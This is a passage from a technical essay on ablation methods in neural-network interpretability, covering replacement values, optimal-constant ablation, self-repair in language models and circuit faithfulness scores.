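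The mean can also spoof. If a component outputs 1, 2 or 3 to stand for three possible answers, the mean of 2 stands for the second answer. The mean can also leak information. Li and Janson averaged separately at each position in the text, but only the longest prompt reached the last position. The mean there would have been that prompt's own value, so they averaged the late positions together.

Resampling sets a = A(x′) for a randomly chosen x′. The replacement is always a value that the component really produces, but it carries definite information about the wrong input. In our example, the resampled value is right by luck half the time and makes the model confidently wrong the other half, so the loss is three times that of a guess that reflects the uncertainty. Resampling can also put the later layers in an unfamiliar state. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be worked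 out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination that never occurs naturally.

Counterfactual ablation sets a = A(x̃), where x̃ resembles x in everything except the feature under study. In one common test, a model completes sentences such as "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", where the next two digits should be above 12. In the matched sentence, the first year ends in 01, so almost any completion is acceptable. Since the two sentences share nearly all their words, the replacement rarely conflicts with the other components. It also deletes less, because it preserves everything the sentences have in common. Someone has to design the pairs for each task, which may be impossible for behaviour as general as writing coherent text. The design of the pair also affects the result. In our example, x̃ has the opposite answer,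 and accuracy falls to 0%. This shows that the component controls the answer, but it overstates what the network loses when the component merely contributes nothing.

Adding noise, a = A(x) + ε, deletes only part of the information, and the amount depends on the size of the noise. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise to find where the language model GPT-2-XL stores facts. They added it to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "the Eiffel Tower", then restored the normal output of a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer.

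Li and Janson repeated this experiment with a trained constant in place of the noise. The intact model gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3% and the constant lowered it to 8.7%, so the noise had probably left some information about the subject in place. The constant also showed more sharply which layers mattered. With the subject replaced by the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2%. But in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 23, groups of five layers recovered more with noise (7.0% on average) than with the constant (1.7%). Researchers who used noise would therefore have seen weak effects in almost all parts of the network.

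### The optimal constant

The constant in that experiment comes from a method that Li and Janson call optimal ablation. It starts from a question: how well could this network do on this task without this component? They answer it by searching for the least harmful constant:

g(a) = average over inputs x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

a* = the value of a that makes g(a) smallest

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, and L is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. This measure compares the output after removal with the network's original predictions, not with the right answers. A removal that corrects some of the network's mistakes therefore counts as damage, even though its removal drop in accuracy would be negative.

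Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean and keeping all the network's weights fixed, because no formula gives it directly. The result is one vector per component, which replaces the component's output on every input.

Using a* as the replacement cannot give a higher loss than zero or mean ablation, because their losses are g(0) and g(mean), and a* minimises g. The same is true of resampling. The resampled value varies but does not depend on the current input, so the average loss for each possible value a is g(a). The total loss from resampling is an average of these losses, so it is also at least g(a*).

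The argument doesn't hold when the replacement depends on x, as it does with noise and counterfactual inputs. These can raise the loss less simply because they delete less information. In our example, the loss is 0.43 with noise and 0.69 with the optimal constant.

The same reasoning separates deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, which is giving the later layers false information. Neither the constant a* nor zero carries information about the current input, so if zero ablation does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The separation is imperfect because every possible value may suggest something false to the later layers. The damage that remains at a* therefore comes from deletion plus any spoofing that no constant can avoid.

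Li and Janson ablated the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2-small one at a time to see how large the difference is in practice. The prompts name two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The counterfactual versions use other names, chosen at random.

| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss, median component (%) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
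|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 31.7 | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9 | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing caused at least 89% of the damage from zero ablation. Even replacing the component's output with its mean tripled the loss. The mean would be the best constant if the later layers were linear and the loss were a squared error, but transformers are far from linear.

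The second column matters more for ranking components, for instance to decide which ones to prune. A rank correlation of 0.59 means that using zeros changes the order a good deal, so zeros do not inflate every loss by the same factor.

This is decent evidence against replacing a component with zeros, but it comes from one task and a small model. It also relies on agreement with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as probably the best of the earlier measures. Such agreement does not prove that either method is right.

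Li and Janson also acknowledge that the smallest loss, which the bound guarantees, could be too small, because a well-chosen constant might activate a second route to the answer that the network does not normally use. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because dormant duplicates would waste capacity. I put less weight on that argument than they do, if only because redundancy is so common in trained networks, including the small digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues examined.

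### Suppressing a lookup memory

Most components share their functions with many others, which makes their removal harder to interpret. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a module with a narrower function. The module, Engram, stores fixed vectors for short sequences of tokens in a large table. It computes an address from the last two or three tokens and looks up the vectors there. A gate between 0 and 1 then scales the result according to how well it fits the context, and the module adds it to the residual stream.

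Cheng and colleagues suppressed the table's output in a trained model and left the rest unchanged. The model kept 29–44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. It kept 81–93% on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the text provided.

The contrast between the tasks is the most informative result, because a model that had simply stopped working would have failed at both. But Cheng and colleagues warn that removing the memory creates a mismatch between training and inference, because the other layers were trained with it and then had to run without it. They concentrate on these two kinds of task because the results were clearest there, and they expect more noise in tasks that mix several abilities. The gate may reduce the mismatch, since the later layers have often received a memory output near zero, though probably never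 at every token of a text. Testing a second replacement value, such as the mean, would help show how much of the collapse on factual tasks is due to spoofing.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added this kind of memory to Qwen models and tested them on biology and chemistry. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 46% to 53% on questions about laboratory protocols but fell from 63% to 56% on a test of understanding molecules, so the average of the two scores was about the same with and without the memory.

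Bi and colleagues then built a switch that turns the memory on only for some inputs. Such a switch might do well just because it uses the memory less often, so they compared it with a random switch that turns the memory on equally often. Their switch did better, which suggests that the choice of inputs matters, not only their number.

### Five attention heads and a drop in arithmetic

Anyone who removes a set of components faces the same question of whether the result depends on which components they removed or only on how many. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that matter most for particular skills. Testing all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B one by one is slow, so they zeroed random sets of about 20 heads, recorded the accuracy for 100 sets, and used a regression to attribute the changes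 in accuracy to a few heads. The regression assumes that the effects of the heads roughly add up. They then removed the five heads with the largest estimated effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Removal from Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (points) | Arithmetic (points) | Four general benchmarks, average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads, zero | −40.6 | −60.2 | −1.0 |
| Five selected heads, mean | −36.3 | −55.4 | −1.0 |
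| Five random heads, zero | −6.0 | +0.9 | −1.1 |

Each comparison tests a different explanation of the 40.6 points. If the zeros had caused most of the damage by spoofing, the mean should have done much less damage. It did 4.3 points less, which is within the variation between random seeds (about 6 points either way). Zeros did far more damage than the mean on GPT-2-small, but that study measured something different. Li and Janson measured the change in predicted probabilities for the median component, and most of those components hardly matter to the task. Bair and colleagues measured accuracy after removing the heads that matter most.

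Removing five random heads did less harm on average than removing the five selected heads, although the average drop of 6.0 points has a standard deviation of 5.8, so a few random sets must have done noticeable harm. The comparison still slightly overstates the effect of the selected heads. Bair and colleagues chose them from over a thousand because removing them lowered GSM8K scores, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too large. The arithmetic column answers this objection well, because removing the heads lowered scores even more on a separate set of arithmetic problems, although they were selected using GSM8K alone.

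Testing on an unrelated task is essential because removing a head can damage the model generally. Removing one head in the second layer of the same model lowers the mathematics scores by 81.3 points on average, twice as much as removing the five selected heads together lowers GSM8K. It also lowers programming scores by 63.4 points and general benchmark scores by 37.9. Without these other tasks, the head would appear to be specific to mathematics. The damaged model repeats a sentence over and over, or answers every programming question with the same function for testing prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and filter them out before they look for specialised ones.

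Repeating the search with other random seeds gave a similar drop in accuracy each time but different lists of heads. With 100 measurements, the search recovered on average only a third of the top five heads found by testing every head individually. Two heads account for most of the drop, and removing just those two lowers accuracy by about 35 points. Earlier research had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The remaining places on the list go to heads with little effect, so which heads fill them is close to arbitrary.

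### Choosing a fair random set

A random set of equal size is a fair comparison only if its members resemble the components being tested. This is hard to ensure in hybrid models, which contain different types of components in very different numbers. Zamba2-1.2B, for example, has 2,368 heads in its state-space layers and only 192 attention heads. A head picked at random is a state-space head 92.5% of the time, so a random set would be a poor test of whether particular attention heads are special among attention heads.

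Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, studied this model and several others to find the heads that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They tested the two types of head separately and together. They also preferred the mean to zeros as a replacement, because zeros may put the network in a state it has never been in. They drew their random heads only from outside the top 20% of their ranking. This prevents important heads from entering the comparison set by chance, but it also makes the contrast larger than drawing from all heads would.

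A layer's position matters at least as much as its type. Borobia and colleagues also examined a second hybrid, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has one mechanism in each layer instead of Falcon-H1's parallel paths. Of its 24 layers, 18 use linear attention and 6 use softmax attention. They removed all the layers of one type and compared the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen layers.

| Layers removed from Qwen3.5-0.8B | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) | Perplexity |
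|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| All 18 linear-attention layers | 20.2 | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers | 19.9 | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 softmax-attention layers | 21.0 | 625 |
| 6 random layers | 20.6 | 41,154 |

As with Falcon-H1, every removal reduces accuracy to the floor. Removing six random layers gives an average perplexity of 41,154, which is 66 times the 625 for removing the six attention layers. Borobia and colleagues read this as a sign that the model tolerates the loss of attention relatively well, but they rightly urge caution. The average covers five trials, and one of them, which happened to remove the first layer, reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, which is better than the result for removing attention.

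Leaving out a single trial reverses the conclusion. The first layer uses linear attention, so removing the attention layers always leaves it in place, while a random set of six layers includes it a quarter of the time. A fairer comparison would draw its random layers from similar depths, use more trials and report the median.

In Falcon-H1, the depth at which a path was removed affected accuracy on MMLU far more than whether it was the state-space or the attention path. Removing the state-space path from the first third of the network lowered accuracy from 56.8% to 25.5%, roughly the level of guessing, while removing it from the last third lowered accuracy only to 53.8%. Removing attention lowered accuracy to 27.8% in the first third and 55.3% in the last.

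Borobia and colleagues point out that the two models' drops are not comparable. In Falcon-H1, they set the output of one path to zero and kept the rest of the block. In Qwen, they skipped the whole layer, including the feed-forward part that follows the attention. A larger drop in Qwen may only mean that they removed more.

### What a removal drop says about standalone capability

Suppose that removing a component hurts performance on a task across several replacement values and seeds, but has little effect on unrelated tasks, and that removing a well-matched random set of components does little harm. We may then conclude that the component's output carries information that the network, as wired, uses for the task and does not get from anywhere else. This does not show that the component can do the task on its own.

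In preliminary experiments, Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads, such as the five mathematics heads, and removed most of the others. Performance was quite poor, and they conclude that the task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient. This fits what the two main mathematics heads attend to. A calculation needs a head that fetches the numbers in a sum, even if other components do the adding. Engram is an even clearer case because its table receives only two or three tokens at a time. It could not understand a trivia question, yet factual performance collapses without it.

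A small drop in performance is also weak evidence that the removed component can't do the task. Replacing its output with an optimal constant removes most of the spoofing, but the drop is still small when another branch does the same job. Other components may also change their outputs after the removal and make up for part of the loss.

Finally, as with DETR's encoder, the drop does not measure how well a network trained without the component would do. Cheng and colleagues trained a second model with the same number of parameters, but with additional experts in place of the Engram memory. It scored only 3.4 points lower on MMLU than the model with Engram.

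## How the rest of the network reacts to a removal

Removing a component changes the residual stream that every later layer reads, and those layers often write something different to it as a result. The drop in performance therefore combines the loss of the component's own contribution with the effects of those later changes. When the later changes restore part of the lost performance, researchers call them self-repair.

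### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate the two with definitions from causal inference. Let Y be the logit of the answer under study. Let z be the component's normal output on some input, z′ its replacement, and m the normal outputs of all the other components on that input. Then:

- total effect = Y(z′, others free to react) − Y(z, m)
- direct effect = Y(z′, others held at m) − Y(z, m)

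The total effect is the removal drop with its sign reversed, measured on a logit instead of an accuracy. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter records the other components' outputs on a normal run and copies them into the ablated run.

In a transformer, a single normal run is enough to calculate the direct effect of every component on the logits. The model divides the final residual stream by a normalisation factor, which grows with the stream's length as a vector, and a fixed matrix turns the result into logits. Because the stream is a sum, each component adds a separate term to each logit as long as the experimenter holds the factor at its normal value. Zeroing one component and freezing the rest removes exactly that term, which is the component's direct effect.

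*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the gap with an early component that contributes x to a logit and a later one that responds by contributing −0.7x. Here they are called P and Q, x is 2, and the rest of the network contributes 1. The table compares this network with another in which Q does nothing until P is removed.

| Contribution to the right answer's logit | P | Q | Rest | Total |
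|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q opposes P: intact | 2 | −1.4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| P removed, Q frozen | 0 | −1.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
| P removed, Q free | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Q is a backup: intact | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| P removed, Q frozen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| P removed, Q free | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 |

In both networks, the direct effect of removing P is a loss of 2, and the total effect is a loss of 0.6. On a yes-or-no question where a positive logit gives the right answer, the opposing network would fail without P if Q were frozen, but it still answers correctly when Q is free to change. An experimenter who counted right answers would therefore record a removal drop of zero for P, even though P is the largest contributor in that network.

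Removing P causes the same drop in both networks, but Q's contribution on a normal run distinguishes them. In the opposing network, Q was already subtracting 1.4 before the removal, so P's net contribution was only 0.6. In the backup network, P contributed the full 2.

The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. An early layer may write nothing that directly affects the answer but still produce information that all the later layers use. McGrath and colleagues found that the early layers of their model had large total effects and almost no direct effects.

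A small drop in accuracy after a removal doesn't always mean that other components reacted. If two redundant branches each add 3 to the logit of the right answer, removing one leaves a logit of 3, so the answer is still right even though the other branch's output hasn't changed. Detecting self-repair therefore requires measuring the outputs of the surviving components as well as the accuracy.

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

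Kevin Wang and colleagues came across the problem in 2022 while studying GPT-2-small on the recipient-naming task that Li and Janson later used. Certain attention heads, which the researchers called name movers, copy the recipient's name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more to the right name. "Negative" name movers, which lower the logit of the right name, also lowered it less. The researchers suspected that training with dropout caused these changes, since dropout encourages redundancy.

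McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on 15 other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the token that the intact model preferred. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which should not happen if later layers only pass the damage on. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

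"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) ablated one layer at a time in a 32-layer language model trained without dropout, then compared the ablated layer's direct effect with the summed changes in direct effect across all later layers. The relationship was strongest at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. For ablations around the middle layers, the later layers' response restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

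The name is a little misleading. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from late MLP blocks that lower the preferred token's logit on normal runs and lowered it less after the ablation. These blocks belong to the opposing network in the table above, not the backup network. After ablations at earlier layers, increased attention contributions accounted for more of the response.

Rushing and Nanda also found that a small number of opposing neurons account for part of the self-repair after a single head is ablated. Another part comes from normalisation and occurs even if no other component changes its output. Suppose the final residual stream has 4 units along the direction of the right answer and 3 units at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so dividing by the length gives a value of 4/5 = 0.8 along the answer direction. Removing a head that wrote 3 of the 4 units would reduce this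 to 1/5 = 0.2 if the divisor stayed at 5. But the length also falls, to about 3.16, so the value is about 0.32 and about a fifth of the loss is restored.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) report in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that Rushing and Nanda concluded self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does have one. In their view, later components respond to an earlier one with a fixed strength, whether the network is intact or damaged, and an ablation only changes the value those components respond to.

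They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Let a core neuron have the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner. The midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 does not distinguish the two statements, and the difference Δ = a′ − a is the signal that does. Overwriting the neuron with a value v then amounts to a dose

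λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the partner's value, which reverses the signal completely.

For example, a neuron might have a value of 6 on one statement and 2 on its partner. The midpoint is then 4, and Δ is −4 for the first statement and +4 for the partner. The dataset mean might be 5, as it would be if three quarters of the statements resembled the first and the rest resembled its partner.

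| Replacement | Value | Dose on the first statement | Dose on its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | the neuron's own | +1 | +1 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | the partner's | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Dataset mean | 5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resampled from the pair | 6 or 2 | +1 or −1 | −1 or +1 |

Zero ablation pushes the signal on the first statement past full reversal, to a value more extreme than the partner's, and doubles the evidence for the correct verdict on the partner. Mean ablation leaves half the signal in place on one statement and reverses it at half strength on the other. Only the midpoint removes the signal from both, and none of the usual methods is designed to use it. With a balanced dataset, the mean is close to the midpoint on average, but the dose formula divides by Δ, so pairs with a small Δ can still receive a large dose. In the experiments, the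 dose from some mean ablations reached a magnitude of 5.1.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 later units responded. A unit here is a single neuron or a single direction in the output of a head or MLP block. To find a unit's contribution E at a given dose, they overwrote it with the value it takes on the partner statement at the same dose and recorded how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. For doses between −1 and +1, they describe the result with a straight line, which they call an affine law:

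E(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, own, is what the unit contributes at the midpoint, where the core no longer distinguishes the statements. The slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call units with a positive slope relays, which pass the core's signal on, and units with a negative slope counterweights, which work against it. Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays.

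One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an intercept of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. Its fitted contribution is −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 at full reversal, so it opposes the correct verdict throughout, but less strongly at each step. An experimenter who ablated the core and watched this neuron would see 1.16 logits of apparent repair by the midpoint, even though the neuron never starts to support the correct verdict.

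A neuron in Mistral-7B is harder to classify. Its intercept is 0.095 and its slope is −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model, 0.095 at the midpoint and 0.188 at full reversal. Most researchers would call it a backup. On the affine account, it is inactive in the intact model because the input it gets from the core cancels the input it gets by other routes. On either description, the neuron can support the verdict without the core's signal, and neither its normal contribution nor the drop from removing it would show this.

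### How far the law reaches

The shape of the response is decent evidence that the opposition is already there before the removal. A component that switches on only after damage should stay flat up to some dose and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, and these lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the untested doses of +0.5 and −0.5, depending on the model. The size of a unit's slope also correlated with how closely its input weights align with the core's output weights, which can be calculated without running the model.

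But "68 of 81 follow the law" overstates the result, because the test checks only whether the slope differs from zero, not whether the response is a straight line. In the simpler version of the fit, with one intercept for both statements, the line explains less than 10% of the variation for two of the 68. A gentle curve also predicted the extra doses considerably better than the line did, although adding the curvature hardly changed the slopes. The data support a smooth response that is roughly proportional to the dose, which is enough for the main argument.

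A more serious limit is the range over which the law holds. Beyond full reversal the response levels off, and for most units the line stops fitting. Zero ablation, one of the most common methods of removal, can easily go past that point, as it does in the worked case, so the law does not predict its effect. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other units. They studied only one task and read the verdict at a single token.

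Ahmad and colleagues did check the law on the task that started the subject. In GPT-2-small, ten of the known heads come late enough to react to a change in two of the name movers. Seven of the ten follow the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belongs to a head that lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Five of the seven are backup name movers, with much smaller slopes, from −0.02 to −0.13. This is useful support from a different model, but ten heads is a small sample. Ahmad and colleagues also do not rule out components that respond only when something is missing.

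For the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues examined closely, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and in half the cases it pushed in the wrong direction. Several units also changed sign at large doses, which rescaling can't cause. These results are compatible with the earlier credit given to normalisation, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped values instead of deleting them. Deleting a large contribution usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in an opposite value need not, and at large doses it lengthens the stream. They say that their result does not carry over to deletion, so measuring how much normalisation matters after a deletion requires experiments that delete something.

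### Layers that cancel each other without any ablation

If opposition already occurs in intact networks, it should be visible without an ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens of text, neighbouring layers averaged roughly −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). If the two vectors are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means the later layer cancels a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

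The similarity alone could reflect a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's output and recorded how the next layer responded. The next layer's opposition grew when they doubled the output and shrank when they reduced it, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the output altogether, some layers, mostly early ones, began to write in its direction. This resembles a backup, though Patrawala and colleagues caution that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

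The cancellation is selective. Along the directions in which the earlier layer writes most strongly, the next layer tends either to undo a small change completely or to amplify it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. The cancellation appears to be learned, since an OLMo model showed no consistent sign of it after 5% of training but clear signs after 21%.

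In ablation experiments, a layer's direct contribution can therefore overstate what survives even one layer later. This cancellation cannot account for all self-repair, because researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2, one of the two model families without the pattern (the other is Phi). Cosine similarity measures what layers write, not whether it affects the answer, so the fifth that a layer cancels may matter a great deal or hardly at all for a given task.

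### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, put the different sources of repair into one account. They wanted to know why compressing a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits, sometimes does little harm. They used the recipient-naming task again and removed heads that retrieve the right name. The score was the logit of the right name minus that of the other name. They split the change as follows:

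H = D − R − B − N

Here D is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the decrease in opposition from heads that normally suppress the right name, B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP blocks, and N is the effect of normalisation.

When ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2-XL, the three sources together restored 0.97 logits, including 0.32 from released suppression and 0.51 from the other components. Gupta and colleagues then tested whether model size matters, using Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablation in each model to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then repeated the ablation while holding some of the reacting heads at their normal outputs.

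| Pythia model | Direct loss D | Output loss H, all free to react | H, main backup heads frozen | H, backup and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing heads that add about 0.8 logits to the right answer slightly improves the score, so ranking components by how much the score drops when they are removed would place these heads among the harmful ones. In the 410M and 1B models, freezing the heads that react to the removal makes the score drop by close to the removed heads' direct contribution, which is strong evidence that the reacting heads were offsetting the loss. This repair is much weaker in the three larger models, with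 an abrupt drop between 1.4B and 2.8B.

Released suppression accounts for most of the repair in the 410M model, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, restoring 0.58 of the 0.80 logits. In the 1B model it restored nothing, and the other heads together contributed 1.11 logits more than before. Suppressing heads alone therefore cannot explain repair in every model. This doesn't refute the affine account, because some of those other heads may themselves have negative slopes, like the backup heads in GPT-2-small.

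Normalisation restored between 1% and 15% of the direct loss in these six models, with the largest share in the 410M model. This experiment deleted outputs, so it tests a case that Ahmad and colleagues did not cover when they swapped them. Rushing and Nanda were right that normalisation contributes to the compensation, but it accounts for the smaller part of it on this task.

The net response can also be small when individual responses are large. In the 12B model, the surviving heads outside the suppressing group contributed only 0.07 logits more after the ablation, yet freezing the 34 main backup heads increased the loss by 0.30. The frozen run includes downstream effects, so the two numbers need not match. Some heads' reactions may also have worsened the damage and partly cancelled the backup in the net sum, though Gupta and colleagues leave that to future work.

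Compression gave similar results. Reducing the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410M model to 4 bits, with a deliberately crude method, lowered their direct contribution by 1.70 logits but the output by only 0.54. In a comparison across sizes with better-chosen settings, the share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% in the smallest model tested to 98% in the largest. Pruning a random half of the heads gave less consistent results. Repair declined with model size when the pruned half happened to include most of the important retrieval heads. Other random choices showed no clear trend, perhaps because pruning also removes heads that would have taken part in the repair.

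All of this evidence comes from one task with templated sentences, and the compression left the suppressing heads untouched. It is still a good reason not to compare removal drops across models of different sizes. A component with the same direct contribution can appear useless in a small model and important in a large one because the rest of the network reacts differently.

### Which way the estimates lean

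How these reactions bias an estimate depends on what "importance" means. The removal drop, which includes the effect of any repair, measures how much worse the network does without the component. More often, people want to know how much the component contributes while the network is intact, and for that purpose each reaction biases the two measures differently.

| What happens after the removal | Removal drop | Direct effect |
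|---|---|---|
| Another component takes over | Too low | About right |
| An opposing component subtracts less | About right | Too high |
| A shorter stream raises the surviving contributions | Too low | Unaffected |
| Later components lose an input they depend on | About right | Too low |

The three measures can differ widely. For the heads in Pythia-410M, the direct contribution is 0.80, the removal drop is −0.07, and the direct contribution minus the released suppression is 0.21. The last is probably the best of the three estimates of what the heads add on balance in the intact model, but it assumes that the suppressing heads were responding only to the heads that Gupta and colleagues removed. In the 12B model, the three figures are 0.85, 0.58 and 0.78, so the choice of measure matters much less.

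The replacement value introduces a further bias, which can overstate or understate the component's importance. A dose below −1 adds false evidence and makes the component look too important on that input. A dose between 0 and +1 leaves part of the component's signal in place and makes it look less important than it is. A dose above +1 can improve performance. Averaging over inputs may hide all of these effects.

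Freezing the later components is the obvious check, and a large difference between the frozen and free results is a clear sign that the removal drop is not a reliable measure of the component's contribution. But the frozen run combines a missing component with outputs computed while it was present, a combination the network may never have encountered in training. In the three larger Pythia models, freezing both groups of heads pushed the loss above the direct contribution of the removed heads, so a frozen run does not simply undo the repair.

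## Running a component with the rest of the network switched off

Freezing the remaining components stops them from reacting to a removal, but their frozen outputs still carry information about the current input. An isolation run removes that information too, by overwriting the output of every component except the ones under study. Because the experimenter has fixed these outputs, no backup head can take over and no opposing neuron can subtract less. However, almost everything that the outputs of the components under study interact with before the network produces its answer is now artificial.

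### The procedure and its two scores

The experimenter first chooses which components to keep. This set, C, may be a single head or a whole circuit. The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a replacement value for every component outside C.
2. Run the test inputs with those values in place. The components in C compute as usual from whatever reaches them, and the network's performance is v(C).
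3. Run the same inputs with nothing overwritten, which gives v(all), and with everything overwritten, which gives v(none).
4. Overwrite C and leave the rest running, which gives v(all without C).
5. Rescale, so that 0 stands for the fully ablated network and 1 for the intact one.

The last step produces two scores:

faithfulness(C) = [v(C) − v(none)] / [v(all) − v(none)]

completeness(C) = [v(all without C) − v(none)] / [v(all) − v(none)]

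*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions, under which a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, because it measures how much the network can still do without C. A score of 0 means that C contained everything that helped.

Faithfulness is the isolation gain of C as a share of the network's total gain over v(none). One minus completeness is the removal drop of C as a share of the same total. The pair therefore puts both measures on one scale, as branch A shows in three of the two-branch networks from earlier:

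| Network | Faithfulness of A | Completeness of A |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant branches | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 |
| B idle | 1 | 0 |

In the redundant network A suffices without being necessary. It passes both tests only when B is idle.

The complete network trivially passes both tests too, so the scores mean little without the size of C. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" rather than "has". They measured performance as the logit of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one, and used the mean as the replacement value. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. But the candidates were all MLP neurons, so the attention layers kept running, even in the run that gave v(none).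 The result therefore shows that few neurons are enough when attention works normally, but not that 200 neurons can do the task by themselves.

Some researchers skip the subtraction of v(none). Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories and let only eight neurons per layer be active at a time. For a prompt about a hungry boy who "went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It keeps 95% of that probability with all but 11 neurons set to zero, and 20% with only those 11 set to zero. Dividing the probabilities directly is harmless if the model hardly ever predicts "eat" with every neuron off. On a yes-or-no question it would be a serious mistake, because an empty circuit in the redundant network would score 50/92, or 0.54.

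### Scores above 1, and parts that suffice without being necessary

Korznikov and colleagues point out that faithfulness can exceed 1 when the rest of the network counteracts the circuit. Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the logit of the right answer, the rest of the network subtracts 1, and overwriting either one sets its contribution to 0. The intact network then gives a logit of 2 and the isolated circuit gives 3, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.5 and its completeness is −0.5.

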